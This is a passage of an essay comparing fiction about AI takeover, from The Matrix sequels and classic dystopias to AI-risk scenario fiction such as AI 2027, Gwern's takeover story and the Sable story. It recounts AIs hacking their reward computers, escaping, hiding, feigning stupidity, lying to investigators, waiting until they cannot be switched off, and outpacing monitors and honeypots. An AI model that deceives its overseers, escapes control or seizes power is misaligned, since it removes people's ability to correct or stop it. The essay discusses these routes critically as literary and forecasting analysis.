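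Zion grows until the machines destroy it. Meanwhile, the rebels follow a prophecy to find the One, a person with unusual powers over the Matrix. He follows it to the machines' central computer, where his arrival lets the machines restart the simulation. He then picks the founders of the next Zion, seven men and sixteen women according to Screen Rant, who know nothing of the earlier cities. This has happened five times, and Neo is the sixth One. The Take's *The Matrix Reloaded, Explained* quotes him telling Morpheus that the prophecy was a lie and "another system of control".

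The arrangement benefits a ruler because people who might have spread doubt among their neighbours instead identify themselves, move to one place and wait for a saviour. The machines go further than Colossus, which only watched its enemies plot, by giving the rebels a city, a faith and a leader. The rebels' survival now needs little explanation, because the machines have chosen to allow it.

The plan fits the first film imperfectly. In that film, Smith tortures Morpheus for the codes to Zion's main computer, which would let the machines destroy the city. But the machines had already destroyed Zion five times, so they should not need the codes. Perhaps the Agents don't know about the plan, or perhaps the Wachowskis hadn't worked it out yet. Zion's population also seems too small. If only one person in a thousand rejected the Matrix, a billion people would produce a million rebels, but Zion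 has about 250,000 inhabitants. Most of the people who reject the Matrix must either die in it or never find the way out.

The Architect gives Neo a choice between two doors. If Neo restarts the system, the machines will destroy Zion but humanity will go on. If he returns to the Matrix to save Trinity, the woman he loves, the system will crash and kill everyone connected to it, and Zion will still fall. His predecessors all restarted the system. Neo goes to save Trinity, and The Matrix 101 presents this as probably humanity's one chance to escape the cycle. It is also a terrible gamble, because Neo has no other plan and, if the Architect is telling the truth, is risking the whole species for one person. His choice does make him unpredictable to a machine that had relied on every One choosing alike.

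### The truce

In *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), the machines' army breaks into Zion and is close to winning, but the machines also face a misaligned AI of their own. Neo destroyed Agent Smith, one of their programs, in the first film, and Smith has come back free of their control and able to copy himself over people and other programs. By the end he has taken over everyone in the Matrix and threatens the machines too.

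Neo travels to the machines' city and offers to stop Smith in return for peace. The machines halt their attack and connect him to the Matrix, where he fights Smith, loses, and lets Smith overwrite him. The machines then send a surge of energy through Neo's body, which destroys every copy of Smith and apparently kills Neo, and they withdraw their army.

Busman also tried to buy his life from the robots in *R.U.R.*, but he had only money to offer. Neo can offer to stop Smith, which the machines urgently need to do but can't do without him. They are hours from defeating Zion, but that victory would be worth little if Smith destroyed them afterwards.

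Once Smith is gone, however, nobody can make the machines keep their promise. The Oracle, the program whose prophecies guided the rebels, asks the Architect for his word that people who want to leave the Matrix will be free to go. He replies, "What do you think I am? Human?" When he asks how long the peace will last, she says, "As long as it can." In *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), set about sixty years later, Zion no longer exists, but some machines have changed sides and live with free humans in a new city.

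The truce leaves the machines in control of the Matrix. Most people inside still don't know it exists, so they can hardly ask to leave. Zion has won its own survival and a way out for people who already suspect something.

### Five earlier dystopias

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate cells shaped like those of a beehive. A worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation, so they seldom leave or touch one another. A young man called Kuno climbs to the surface without permission, and the Machine's repair equipment drags him back. He learns that people are living up there, although the authorities teach that the air is deadly. Forster's cells closely resemble the pods in *The Matrix*, and both stories have free people beyond the system. But no war put Forster's people in their cells, and they know about the Machine and love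 it, and many come to worship it.

Yevgeny Zamyatin finished *We* in the early 1920s, and it first appeared in English in 1924. Citizens of the One State have numbers instead of names and live in glass buildings, inside a wall that keeps out the wild country. D-503, a mathematician who is building a spaceship, falls in love with I-330, whose rebel group has allies beyond the wall and wants his ship. As in *The Matrix*, a woman from the resistance draws a technical expert out of a life he had never questioned. The One State's police learn of the plan, and its surgeons remove D-503's imagination, after which he calmly watches I-330 being tortured. But the rebels have breached the wall, and fighting continues in the city as the book ends. I-330 had told him that there is no final revolution, just as there is no final number. In the *Matrix* sequels, the Architect makes use of an endless series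 of revolutions, since each one lets him restart his system.

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) has a false opposition. Winston Smith hates the ruling Party and hopes that a secret Brotherhood is working against it. O'Brien, a senior official, pretends to be a member, recruits Winston and sends him a banned book that explains how the Party rules. After Winston's arrest, O'Brien says he helped write the book. The rebels in the *Matrix* films are in a similar position, because the prophecy they live by came from a program. But Zion is a real city with weapons, whereas Winston never learns whether the Brotherhood exists. The Party also uses its false opposition to trap people one at a time, while the machines let the rebels become an army before destroying them.

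Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) is set in an America where machines have taken over most work and a computer plans the economy. Engineers and managers live well, while almost everyone else must choose between the army and a public works corps. Paul Proteus, a manager, joins a revolt after his superiors ask him to spy on it. The rebels smash machines across his home town. Before their leaders have surrendered, a crowd gathers around a broken soft-drink machine and cheers when a man, glad to finally have something useful to do, gets it working again.

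A scene in *Reloaded* raises the same difficulty. One of Zion's councillors takes Neo to see the machines that supply the city's air, heat and water, and remarks that nobody cares how a thing works "as long as it works". Neo thinks Zion is different from the Matrix because its people could switch these machines off. The councillor agrees that they could, but reminds him what would happen to the people if they did. Even if Zion won its war, its people would still need these machines to live.

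Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970) comes closest to *Reloaded*. A computer called UniComp decides where people live, what work they do and whether they may have children, and monthly drug treatments keep them contented. Chip, who has learned to avoid the full dose, escapes to an island of other misfits, which the rulers know about and leave alone. He leads a party to blow up the computer, but one of his companions is an agent who delivers them to Wei, the head of a small group that secretly controls UniComp. Wei congratulates them and offers them a life of luxury as fellow rulers, because he wants people clever enough to get that far.

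In both stories, the rulers leave dissidents a refuge, and when the hero attacks the centre, they make him an offer they had prepared. Wei uses rebellion to find talented successors, and the Architect uses it to restart a computer program. Chip accepts the offer and waits until another group of rebels arrives with explosives, which he uses to destroy UniComp. Neo refuses at once. Chip's approach is probably wiser, but it depends on Wei being human and able to misjudge a new colleague.

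### Influence and resemblance

Some of the Wachowskis' sources are visible in the film. Neo follows a white rabbit, and Morpheus talks about Wonderland and the rabbit hole, so Lewis Carroll is certainly a source. Neo keeps illegal software in a hollowed-out copy of *Simulacra and Simulation* by the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, and Morpheus borrows Baudrillard's phrase "the desert of the real". *A Myth About Truth, Reality, and Self-Actualization* (2016) recounts a well-known anecdote in which the Wachowskis showed the producer Joel Silver *Ghost in the Shell*, a 1995 Japanese animated film, and said they wanted to do the same thing "for real".

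The evidence for a connection with the five dystopias is mainly similarity of plot. The most likely deliberate reference is Neo's apartment number, 101, which is also the number of the torture chamber in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. But the number may be a joke about binary code, and even a deliberate reference would show only that the Wachowskis knew a very famous book. The planned rebellion in *Reloaded* resembles Levin's plot more than Orwell's, but any writer who wants to surprise an audience that supports the rebels might think of making the ruler secretly responsible for the rebellion.

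The links among the older books are much better documented. Orwell reviewed *We* in 1946, three years before he published *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Vonnegut said in a *Playboy* interview that he had cheerfully ripped off the plot of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) for *Player Piano*, and that Huxley had done the same to *We*. Huxley denied borrowing from *We*. By 1999, a writer could learn the whole pattern from Orwell alone, or from the many films that imitate him, without reading Zamyatin or Levin. It is fair to say that the Wachowskis owe this tradition a debt, but that does not prove they read any particular book.

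Warner Bros.'s *Philosophy and The Matrix* (2003), an introduction to a set of essays on the film, describes "The Brave New World of The Matrix" by Hubert and Stephen Dreyfus. The essay argues that the worst thing about life in the Matrix is that the machines limit people's ability to create anything truly new, rather than that people have false beliefs. This is a good account of what people in many dystopias lose, and it applies even to those who know the truth and don't mind. In the first film, a rebel called Cypher betrays his friends in exchange for a comfortable life in the simulation because, like the people in Forster's cells, he would rather be looked after.

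### Rulers who care what people think

Dystopian rulers usually care what their subjects think and feel. The One State operates on people's brains to make them content. O'Brien could have had Winston shot on the day of his arrest, but he spends months making him love the Party first. Wei wants the best rebels to work for him. Because these rulers need living subjects and want them to believe, rebels have something to threaten. A person can refuse to believe, tell someone else about their doubts or pretend to believe, as Chip does.

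Like the rulers in dystopian fiction, the machines in *The Matrix* care whether people accept their situation. The argument for AI risk gives little reason to expect this. Bostrom's machine that calculates pi would have no use for people's bodies once it could maintain itself. It would not care whether they accepted their situation, so it would not simulate 1999 for them or provide a city like Zion for those who rejected the simulation. Waking up is the turning point of Neo's story because the machines depend on his being asleep, but people who saw through the lies of Bostrom's machine would be no safer.

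An indifferent AI might still have a temporary reason to manage people's beliefs. While it needs human workers, or people might be able to switch it off, it would benefit from their trust, and exposing its deception might do real damage. The film's theme of deception therefore partly applies to a machine that has not yet won. In *The Matrix*, however, the machines still need to deceive people generations after their victory, and that lasting need depends on the bad physics of using humans as a power source.

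In defense of dystopian fiction, some of it doesn't depend on an attentive ruler. Forster's Machine has a Central Committee, but nobody in the story is plotting to enslave anyone. People hand over one task after another to the Machine because it makes life more comfortable, until each person understands only a small part of the Machine and no one understands the whole. Vonnegut's managers sincerely believe that they have improved the country. Both stories resemble the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and his co-authors consider a real danger, and neither requires a machine that has a use for human bodies or an opinion about human minds.

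They also make resistance look difficult in a way that the *Matrix* films mostly avoid. Neo has an enemy he can find and bargain with, while Kuno can only warn his mother that the Machine is stopping, and she doesn't know what he means. When the music falters and the bathwater smells, people complain to a committee, then get used to the faults. Eventually the committee admits that the equipment that repairs the Machine itself needs repair. By then nobody knows how to mend it, and when the Machine stops, everyone in the cells dies.

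## Stories by people who think AI takeover is possible

Some people who fear a real AI takeover write *scenario fiction*, stories meant to show how one could happen. They try to leave out anything that couldn't happen, whereas *The Matrix* could include bad physics because it didn't have to be a forecast. Four examples of scenario fiction, published between 2008 and 2025, contain hardly any fighting. Their outcomes depend on whether a company, a laboratory or a government stops the machine while it is still weak, and usually nobody does.

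### Why these writers use fiction

Yudkowsky wrote two of the four stories, one of them with Soares. This is surprising, because he coined the term "generalising from fictional evidence" for the mistake of treating invented events as data about the world. *If Anyone Builds It* advises people to ignore fiction in most cases and analyse each technology on its own terms.

A story can be useful without being evidence. Someone may reject the whole argument because they can't imagine how a computer program could defeat humanity, and one worked-out example can help them imagine it. The author still has to argue separately that a takeover is likely.

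Writing a story also tests the author's own thinking. A storyteller has to decide what the AI does at each step and why nobody stops it, while an essayist can simply assert that it would find a way to win. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) say that their scenario *AI 2027* would have lost much of its value if they had simply asserted that the AI's intelligence would bring it victory. Having to be concrete gave them a much better sense of the choices people would face.

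### The gap seen from the stronger side

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky makes humanity the superintelligence. The story is set in a world where people are cleverer than in ours, so that one in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one per second. The changes encode a picture, and a second picture arrives ten years later. By the third, physicists have worked out a good deal about the physics of the place the pictures show, which has different dimensions from their own world.

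Yudkowsky wants to show how much a clever mind can learn from very little. He explains that one bit of information, a single yes or no, can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. At that rate, twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one possibility from a million, and the first picture contains over four million bits, though many are redundant. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering Einstein's theory of gravity by the third frame.

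Thousands of years later, people realise that the pictures show aliens trying to teach them the word for "rock". The aliens are rather dim, and people are almost certainly living in a simulation on the aliens' computer. They pretend to be stupid, study the aliens' psychology and gradually gain power in the aliens' world. The contact takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity, so each alien second lasts about 1,900 human years. If an alien needed ten seconds to reach a switch, people would have about 19,000 years to prepare.

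The aliens built the computer, so they could have acted at any time before the end, most easily before they taught people how to reply. They don't fight because they "never suspected a thing". The story puts readers who would expect to outwit a dangerous computer on the computer's side, from which the jailers look hopelessly slow.

The reversal helps readers imagine the gap, but it also makes two assumptions easier to miss. Yudkowsky hardly explains why the people want to get out of the simulation, and few readers will ask, because they would want to get out too. A machine might not, unless something like instrumental convergence gave it a reason. The story also assumes an enormous difference in speed, about 60 billion to one. In *AI 2027*, the most important AI thinks fifty times faster than a human. Three days would give it five months of thinking time, which is a large advantage but far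 less than the half a billion years in Yudkowsky's story.

### A company that stays within the rules

Gwern Branwen (2022), a pseudonymous essayist, wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* to help people imagine a very fast takeover using only known techniques. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine experiment and goes out to the bars. His program learns by trial and error, and overnight it becomes far more capable than anyone expected. It also discovers that it could earn the greatest possible reward by taking control of the computers that calculate its score and making sure nobody can ever interfere with them.

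An international agreement was supposed to prevent this. After an earlier accident, governments required a month's notice and an ethics board's approval for any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days. (One petaflop-day is a day's work for a computer that does a quadrillion calculations per second.) The limit seemed safe because the accident had probably required more than 75,000. The researcher's run falls below the limit, so he avoids a wait for approval that would have made him miss his deadline for answering a reviewer. The run is legal, but his program is efficient enough to be dangerous with less computation than the limit.

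The program spreads around the world within days. The one institution that notices is a national laboratory with an enormous AI called LevAIthan. Its builders have made it safe by dividing it into weaker parts and having people check the messages between them, which also makes it slow. On Monday it finally tells its overseers to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". The managers who read this have no authority to push any button, only to check whether it is a false alarm, so they run the analysis again. The rogue program destroys LevAIthan before they finish.

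By Wednesday a few people understand what is happening, and on Thursday some of them start shutting down parts of the internet. Law-abiding companies go offline, which causes a worldwide recession, but the program keeps running elsewhere. Some governments take the shutdown for an act of war. Within a month the program has won. Branwen's last headings, "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century", have no text under them.

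The story depends on luck, and Branwen admits that a program of this size would probably not have made the breakthrough. The program's victory isn't certain either. It can't tell whether its makers have noticed its escape, so it moves fast to avoid being shut down. Branwen calls this its biggest mistake, since nobody has noticed and a slower approach would have been safer. People therefore have several days in which an alert company might have beaten it, but they don't know this.

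### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast told as a story, almost month by month. The team included Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a situation as a game, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

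An American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AIs to speed up research on the next. By September 2027, it has 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 and is making a year's progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of questions the trainers couldn't tell honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Safety researchers find several worrying signs but no proof. They want to stop using Agent-4, but DeepCent, a Chinese company, is only two months behind.

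In October, a whistleblower sends the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders hold summits to demand a pause. This is the closest the story comes to an uprising. It mainly leads to the creation of a committee of company leaders and government officials, who vote on whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, they vote 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect its own interests, and Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to politicians and generals. China's leader, frightened, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the Americans refuse because they are winning. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup at this point, but it waits because people might still manage to switch it off. Skynet, by contrast, lost its best chance by letting its operators notice the danger too early.

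In *AI 2027*, people probably lose their last chance to keep control of their future in December 2027, but they don't die until mid-2030. In the meantime, they get new medicines, a generous income and astonishing entertainment, and they mock the researchers whose predicted disasters keep failing to happen. By late 2029, everyone knows the AIs could overpower humanity, but people trust them more with each week that passes without trouble. The Chinese and American systems have also secretly agreed to merge their interests. Their joint successor then kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the few survivors. The AI's control of governments and the media has already prevented any organised resistance.

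In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so the two endings differ by two members' votes. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share and brings in outside experts. They question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement speeds up research twentyfold, compared with Agent-4's seventyfold, but people can read the reasoning of the new model, Safer-1. This investigation is the closest thing to a battle that humans win in any of the four stories.

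Success still requires the researchers to find better training methods within months, China to hold back from war, and the committee to leave an American election mostly alone. By April 2028, the AIs again work too fast for people to follow. If the researchers have made a mistake, they won't find out until it is too late. The AIs turn out to be obedient, so humans remain in charge. But according to *AI 2027*, the real power over the AIs lies with the committee, a group of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials, and most people have little say.

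*AI 2027* favors the committee's decision to slow down but doesn't recommend the rest of that ending as a plan. The ending was written second, to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point, and a note to the scenario says it was harder to write.

### Sable and a fairly careful company

One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) is a story. A company called Galvanic has just finished training Sable, an advanced reasoning model, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Sable has goals its makers never intended. It escapes, hides and gathers resources. Later it causes an epidemic of cancers, and people desperate for treatments give AI systems more computing power. They fight the disease without realising that Sable is a more dangerous enemy.

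Galvanic is fairly careful. It has other AIs supervise Sable and sets honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that if the company had taken no precautions, readers might have thought Sable won only because the story was cynical about AI companies. It adds that the most reckless real companies will probably be much worse.

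*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Sable might then have become superintelligent at once, and the story could have skipped from the start of its first chapter to the events of its last. Its authors thought this was entirely plausible but expected readers to find it less so, which is partly why the story includes a period when Sable is still weak enough to fail. They think the only dependable moment to stop Sable is before Galvanic trains it.

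Sable has no rival AI of equal ability that might have stopped it. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website for *If Anyone Builds It* that this is partly for realism. *AI 2027* does include a rival, but its presence alone doesn't save anyone. In both endings, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate with each other, and the Chinese one betrays its own government.

### What takes the place of the battle

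| Story | Who could have acted | When the chance passes | Who fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alien message | The aliens running the simulation | At the latest, during the three days of contact | Nobody |
| Branwen's program | The researcher, his company, the laboratory's managers | Within the first week | LevAIthan and some network operators, too late |
| *AI 2027*, race | The committee and the president | About December 2027 | Nobody with any power |
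| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The same people | They act in October 2027 | Investigators, who catch Agent-4 lying |
| Sable | Galvanic, or governments able to forbid the training | When Galvanic trains Sable, or soon after | Nobody who knows what the enemy is |

Most of these people must choose whether to accept a definite, immediate loss to avoid an uncertain danger. Branwen's researcher would miss a deadline, and the committee in *AI 2027* would give up a two-month lead over China. Butler's professor had the same difficulty when he asked his country to destroy useful machines because of what they might become.

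The laboratory managers who check for a false alarm are behaving sensibly by ordinary standards. They lose because the machine gains strength faster than they gather evidence, and the author sets both speeds. If the machine had needed a year to spread, they would have had time to finish their check and tell someone with authority. The stories are therefore weak evidence that real institutions would be too slow, because nobody knows how fast a real machine would grow. They are most useful as an argument for deciding in advance who may shut the machine down and on what evidence.

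### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the ending of their story as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible", but they chose the plot leading to it because it was slow and easy to follow. In his Astral Codex Ten review of the book, Alexander also notes their warning that the story is just an example and that nobody can know for sure.

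Someone can be confident of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. *AI 2027* compares predicting the strategy of an AI that is better than the best humans to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Almost anyone can predict that a world champion will beat a beginner, but only someone who plays as well as the champion could predict the champion's moves.

Chess ratings quantify this. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, 400 gives 0.91, and 800 gives 0.99. Calculating these scores doesn't require predicting any moves. If a good commentator can guess each of the champion's moves with 80% accuracy, the chance of guessing ten in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even a commentator who is 99% sure of the result will almost certainly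 guess some of the moves wrong over a full game.

Every detail added to a work of scenario fiction makes the story less likely to come true as written, even if it makes the story more convincing. So showing that one step in Sable's plan would fail doesn't refute the ending if Sable had other options.

But the comparison doesn't prove that the machine would win. Chess ratings summarise many games played under fixed rules, in which both players start with the same pieces. There is no such record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence, and people would start with the power stations, factories and armies. Even a chess champion can lose to a much weaker player after giving away enough pieces at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need an argument from outside the story that the gap in ability would be large enough to outweigh these advantages.

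### What reviewers objected to

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering vague theoretical arguments instead of evidence. Nearly every chapter of their book opens with an allegory or is itself a story. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably agree that the Sable story isn't evidence, since they say much the same about all fiction. But if any failed step in the story could be replaced with another, readers may still fairly ask what observation would count against the theory. No detail of the story can settle that, so the answer has to come from the book's arguments about how AIs acquire goals and how large the capability gap would be.

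Clara Collier objected to the certainty of the book's conclusion. In her Asterisk review, *More Was Possible*, she wrote that roughly the first two-thirds of the book repeat a case that Yudkowsky's circle had made by 2008, and that things have happened since then. *Contra Collier on IABIED* agreed that details matter but called the review disappointing. Collier replied in a comment on it that people had misunderstood her. She agreed that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high, but said the book had set out to prove that current methods will fail, not just that they might.

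This is a strong objection to the title but a weaker one to the story. A single example is enough to support the claim that something might happen, but even a hundred would not establish that it will. Collier also denied believing that gradual progress would definitely keep people safe. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss whether the world would be better prepared if the story started later, and sum up their answer as "We can hope so."

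Kraus (2025) also treats the matter as open in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare. He recalls that Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" for his research institute on April Fool's Day in 2022, supposedly as a joke. Humanity, Yudkowsky said, was not going to solve the problem or try very hard. He was therefore already pessimistic about resistance before he and Soares published the Sable story.

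Other reviewers disagreed about how much the writing mattered. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read, which is a failing in a book that uses stories to reach the public. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argued that when a book claims everyone will die, all that matters is whether it is right.

*AI 2027* answers two objections in advance. It denies that the scenario is hype for the AI industry, saying that its team has no wish to promote AI and finds it strikingly plausible that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. It also denies that the team is trying to bring about the events in the scenario, and says the team hopes they will not happen.

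### How *AI 2027* has held up

The *AI 2027* team wanted people to be able to check their predictions. They had some reason for confidence. In a shorter scenario written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, one of them had correctly predicted AIs that reason in steps, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. By the team's own account, that scenario also got many things wrong.

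*AI 2027* is less certain about its dates than its title suggests. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the forecast's single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. The date by which the forecast thought it as likely as not to have arrived was somewhat later. The scenario also has AIs going from matching a good research engineer to surpassing everyone at everything within 2027, but the forecast was that this might happen up to five times faster or slower, which at the slow end would take about five years.

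In the team's first public assessment of its timeline, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", according to Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. At that time, the team expected AIs to be able to write software on their own in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in about 2034. In April 2026, it revised its forecasts to earlier dates.

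Some of AI 2027's predictions for late 2026 are easy to check, such as a protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington and annual revenue of $35 billion for the leading company. But checking them can't show whether an AI like Agent-4 would be misaligned or how a committee would vote. AI 2027 says its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and the takeover comes later. If AI progressed more slowly, the basic danger would remain, but people would have longer to notice it and agree on what to do.

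In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describing what they think should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it in a podcast introduction, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify and ban runaway self-improvement by AIs. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade spent making it safe and spreading its power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team wants all the major powers to join such a deal, and that Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained AI. In one ending of *AI 2027*, American leaders turn down a pause, and in the other the two governments fail to agree on one. In *Plan A*, they agree early enough for it to matter. This is close to Butler's idea of acting while people are still stronger, except that the governments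 intend to build superintelligence in the end.

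## How the stories make resistance possible

The governments in *Plan A* avoid a fight by agreeing early. In most of the other stories, the machine is already dangerous when people start to resist, so the author has to give them a way to hurt an enemy that is supposed to be far more capable than they are. The table applies the four opening questions to the main works.

| Work | Main gap | Why the machine doesn't win at once | What people do | What decides the outcome |
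|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* | Calculation only | It isn't trying to, and it needs people for fuel and repairs | Fight a civil war, then ban machines | The anti-machinists win the war |
| *Dune* | Unclear, since people use machines to enslave others | Herbert doesn't explain | Revolt, then ban computers | The revolt succeeds, but the first novel doesn't explain how |
| *R.U.R.* | Numbers, weapons and transport | Most robots have no wish to rebel until leaders appear | Barricade a house and try to bargain | Robots already do all the work and soldiering |
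| *Horizon Zero Dawn* | Production | Consuming all life on Earth takes more than a year | Fight for time while building another AI | The swarm wins, but GAIA later shuts it down |
| *The Terminator* | Production and speed of thought | It relies on patrols, camps and assassins | Storm the camps, then protect Connor's mother | People capture the defence grid and mainframes |
| *Robopocalypse* | Control of machines everywhere | It runs its armies through one antenna | Sabotage, reprogram robots, ally with free androids | An android destroys the mainframe |
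| *Colossus* | Thinking, and control of nuclear missiles | It wins early, but wants people alive | Secretly disarm the missiles | Colossus is watching, and holds cities hostage |
| "With Folded Hands" | Numbers, coordination and production | It wins early, but its purpose is to protect people | Attack the central brain | The brain's defences hold |
| *The Matrix* and sequels | Numbers and production | It uses people for power | Free captives, defend a city, negotiate | A rogue program threatens both sides |
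| Branwen's story | Speed and copies | It needs a few days to spread | Cut off parts of the internet, too late | Nobody with authority acts in the first week |
| *AI 2027* | Thinking, speed and numbers | People can still switch it off, so it waits | Investigate and vote | Two committee members' votes |
| Sable's story | Thinking | It starts weak and has to gather resources | Supervise it, then help it without knowing | Galvanic trains it in the first place |

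The size of the gap in power between people and machines is a poor guide to who wins. Colossus ends up ruling the world without robots or factories, while Skynet has both and loses. People win outright in *Erewhon*, *Dune*, *The Terminator*, *Robopocalypse* and the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*. In *Erewhon* and *AI 2027*, they act while they can still smash the machine or switch it off. In *The Terminator* and *Robopocalypse*, they reach a centre that the machine can't function without. Herbert says too little about the fighting in *Dune* to explain the victory. None of these works clearly shows people defeating a machine that is stronger than they are, has no centre and needs nothing from them.

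### Six devices that narrow the gap

Most of the works use more than one device to make humans and AI more evenly matched. *The Terminator*, for example, gives the machines crude soldiers and a central computer, and the humans a warning from the future.

Skynet is the clearest case of a machine that fights at human level. Čapek's robots also fight much as people do, but with enough captured guns to win. A real machine would fight like this only if it were bad at war or couldn't get the materials for better weapons. Either is possible, but the story needs Skynet to keep fighting badly for decades, even though it is supposed to learn quickly.

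If a machine has a single point of failure, people can beat it without defeating its army. Archos has its antenna and mainframe, and the computer in *This Perfect Day* has a central site that a few people with explosives can destroy. Verdict's *AI in film* recounts how the heroine of *T.I.M.* (2023), a thriller about a household robot, uses a safe phrase to stop the robot. This plot device requires a machine that can't copy itself or has chosen not to. The machine might run only on rare hardware, or fear that its copies would become rivals. People must also be able to reach and damage the weak point, which Sledge fails to do with the humanoids' central brain.

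In some stories, people can resist because the machine needs something from them. The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* need the formula for making more robots, Colossus needs builders, and the machines in *The Matrix* need human bodies. This need protects people only if the machine recognises it before killing them, which the robots in *R.U.R.* fail to do. People also have to be able to refuse together, and Colossus prevents this by threatening whole cities. A real AI would almost certainly depend on people at first, because somebody has to run the power stations and replace broken computers. This plot device is therefore most believable early in a takeover and becomes less believable as people hand these jobs to machines.

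An AI ally can give people the same strengths as the enemy. The reprogrammed Terminator in *Terminator 2*, the free androids in *Robopocalypse*, and GAIA are examples. In *Atlas* (2024), the heroine joins her mind to a helpful AI to defeat a hostile one. The ally has to be capable enough, ready in time and loyal. Loyalty is the hardest to secure, because people who knew how to build a dependable AI might not have built a hostile one. In *Robopocalypse*, people are lucky that the androids choose to help. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, they settle for a slower system whose reasoning they can read. The film scholar Paula Murphy, writing about *Atlas* for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, suggests that people's practical and emotional ties to AI may be a greater threat than one rogue machine, because the ties are far harder to capture or destroy. A resistance that relied on a friendly AI would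 have such ties from the start.

Help can also come from outside the conflict. Wells used bacteria to kill his Martians, and Jones brought in Martians to defeat Colossus. In the *Terminator* films, time travel gives Sarah a bodyguard who knows what is coming and gives Dyson physical proof of a danger that doesn't exist yet. Outside help works only if it is beyond the machine's control and hurts the machine more than it hurts people. A severe solar storm might damage an AI's computers, but it could also cut off the electricity that people need for water and hospitals. Because nobody can plan on a lucky rescue, this device is more useful to writers than to people planning resistance.

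Finally, the machine's goals may leave people alive. Colossus has to prevent war, and the humanoids have to protect people. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a computer called AM kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. This device works only if the machine's goals involve people in some way, whether or not its makers intended that, and the goal of Bostrom's pi-calculating machine does not. Survival also only gives people time to resist, and they still need a workable plan. Forbin and Underhill both survive, but neither has one left.

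### Writing about a mind greater than one's own

Some of the machines' weaknesses may come from their authors' limits. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who also taught mathematics and computer science, ran into this problem early in his career. "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), the first story he sold in the United States, was about a chimpanzee with artificially increased intelligence. The "important" sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment, but Vinge never wrote it. *Vinge's Law*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, reprints his recollection that he once tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor who had published Williamson. Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

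Yudkowsky turned this into a rule that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be equally clever to know what a much cleverer character would do. In resistance stories, a writer has to invent the machine's strategy, and a screenwriter who can think of Skynet's plan can also think of a way to defeat it.

In *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025), James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's view silly. He points out that Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before anyone went into space, and had already published *Slan*, A. E. van Vogt's novel about superhumans. Harris also mentions Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation turns a man with a learning disability into a genius who masters languages and does brilliant research. He finds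 this easy to believe because the man reaches only the upper limit of existing human abilities. The example shows that authors can write convincingly about a modest increase in intelligence. But Campbell's objection is strongest when the gap in intelligence is large, which is also when it is hardest to explain how people could resist.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce minds greater than human ones, probably between 2005 and 2030. He called this the singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would then stop working. He wrote that science fiction writers had felt the effect first, as "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place unknowable beings millions of years in the future, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to an age after humans.

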